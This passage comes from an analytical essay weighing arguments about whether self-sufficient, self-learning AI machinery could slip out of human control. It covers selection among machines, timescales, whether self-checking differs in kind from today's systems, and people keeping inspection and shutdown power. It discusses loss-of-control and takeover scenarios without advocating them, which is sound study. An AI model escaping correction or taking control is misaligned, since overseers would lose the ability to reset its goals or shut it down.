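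Sandberg finds Landry's argument interesting but doesn't accept it as it stands. He thinks the outcome depends on who controls the machines and on the economics and goals that determine what they build. Biological evolution changes organisms gradually and can't cross a gap if the steps in between are a disadvantage, whereas engineers can switch from balloons to aeroplanes without building anything in between. Sandberg therefore expects intelligent agents to shape the long run more than blind selection does. He adds that agents who compete with and copy each other undergo a kind of cultural evolution. Landry could still be partly right, since companies or countries might adopt harmful machinery because their rivals had.

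Sandberg is closer to the optimists on reliability. He thinks AI may cross a threshold like the one von Neumann found for circuits, after which combining several unreliable systems would make errors extremely rare. He thinks this could happen within a few years, though he says nobody knows where the threshold is. Von Neumann's result requires independent faults and a defined right answer. These conditions might hold for redundant AIs that write software to a clear specification, but they would hardly hold for AIs that judge what an economy should leave alone.

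### How long it would take

Ellen puts the relevant period at decades to centuries, and reports Landry's estimate that selection among the components would wipe out whole ecosystems in less than 500 years. Ellen argues that the process could be this fast because machines could reuse existing functions instead of evolving them from nothing, copy code almost instantly, and replace hardware in months, while a human generation takes decades.

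These are good reasons to expect selection among machines to be faster than among animals, but they don't yield a date. In the model above, a variant with a 10 per cent advantage and monthly cycles would grow from one part in a million to half the population in 12 years. With an advantage of 0.1 per cent and yearly cycles, it would take 13,800 years. No self-sufficient machinery exists, so nobody has measured these quantities in it. Ellen's essay doesn't show how Landry arrived at his figure.

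### Whether such machinery would be categorically different

Ellen's second question in the 2024 exchange was whether machinery that no longer needed people would operate in a categorically different way from today's systems. A difference is one of degree if engineers can deal with it by doing more of what they already do, and one of kind if their methods lose something that extra effort can't replace. A difference in kind would undermine the comparison with aircraft and data centres, but it would not prove step five.

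Petillo named two differences between people managing today's systems and a superintelligence managing itself. The first is that the superintelligence would shape events across the whole world. This is mainly a difference of degree, because people have already brought a global side effect of technology under control. Chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans damaged the ozone layer. Scientists warned of the danger in 1974, governments agreed in 1987 to cut production of the chemicals, and the layer is slowly recovering. Testing is the exception, because an engineer can try out a new part in one factory, but nobody can test in advance for an effect that appears only when machinery covers the planet. The ozone layer can recover from such an effect because the damage was slow and reversible.

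Petillo's second difference, that the machinery would not depend on living things, is a difference in kind. People who ruin their farmland go hungry, so they have a reason to stop even if they don't care about the land. Designers could instead give machinery a goal of protecting life, but something would have to preserve that goal as the machinery changed, whereas a need for food persists because those who ignore it die. When Petillo asked whether the argument would apply to bioengineered creatures that did the work of AI, the answer was that it would apply to a limited extent at most.

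It is less clear how much protection this dependence provides. People have driven many species to extinction without suffering much for it, and they now protect whales they could live without. Machinery that needed no living thing would lack this safeguard, but people have never relied on it alone.

Continual change in code and hardware separates self-learning, self-maintaining AI from today's systems only in degree. Some companies already update their software several times a day, and the X-15's controller adjusted itself throughout each flight. One participant in the 2024 thread thought learning made the difference one of kind. The participant argued that control gets easier in other kinds of engineering as people learn more, but that the AI keeps learning too, so the unknown factors may never become fewer. This is still a question of whether checking can keep up with change, which is a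 matter of degree. The difference becomes one of kind only if the changes can affect the checker itself or the standard it applies.

Self-sufficient learning machinery differs in kind from today's systems because nothing outside it can correct it. When automation failed at Amazon and Facebook, people outside it made the repairs, and someone other than the cart's learning controller replaces the cart's brakes. If machinery has to check itself, every check comes from something that shares its history and parts. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* counts the ability to set and reset goals as part of being in control, and people would no longer have that ability. *A Bifurcation-Theoretic Framework for the Controllability of Emergent Intelligent Systems* argues that a controller must also be able to act against the interests of what it controls, and that only institutional structure can secure this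 independence.

But this last difference doesn't follow from Ellen's definition, which says only that the machinery doesn't need people. A country that grows all its own food can still admit weapons inspectors. People could likewise keep the right and the means to inspect a self-sufficient economy and shut parts of it down, although they could no longer enforce this by withholding supplies. They would have to secure that power early. In the same paper's mathematical model, a system that gets out of control settles into a new stable state, and restoring the conditions from just before control was lost is not enough to regain it.
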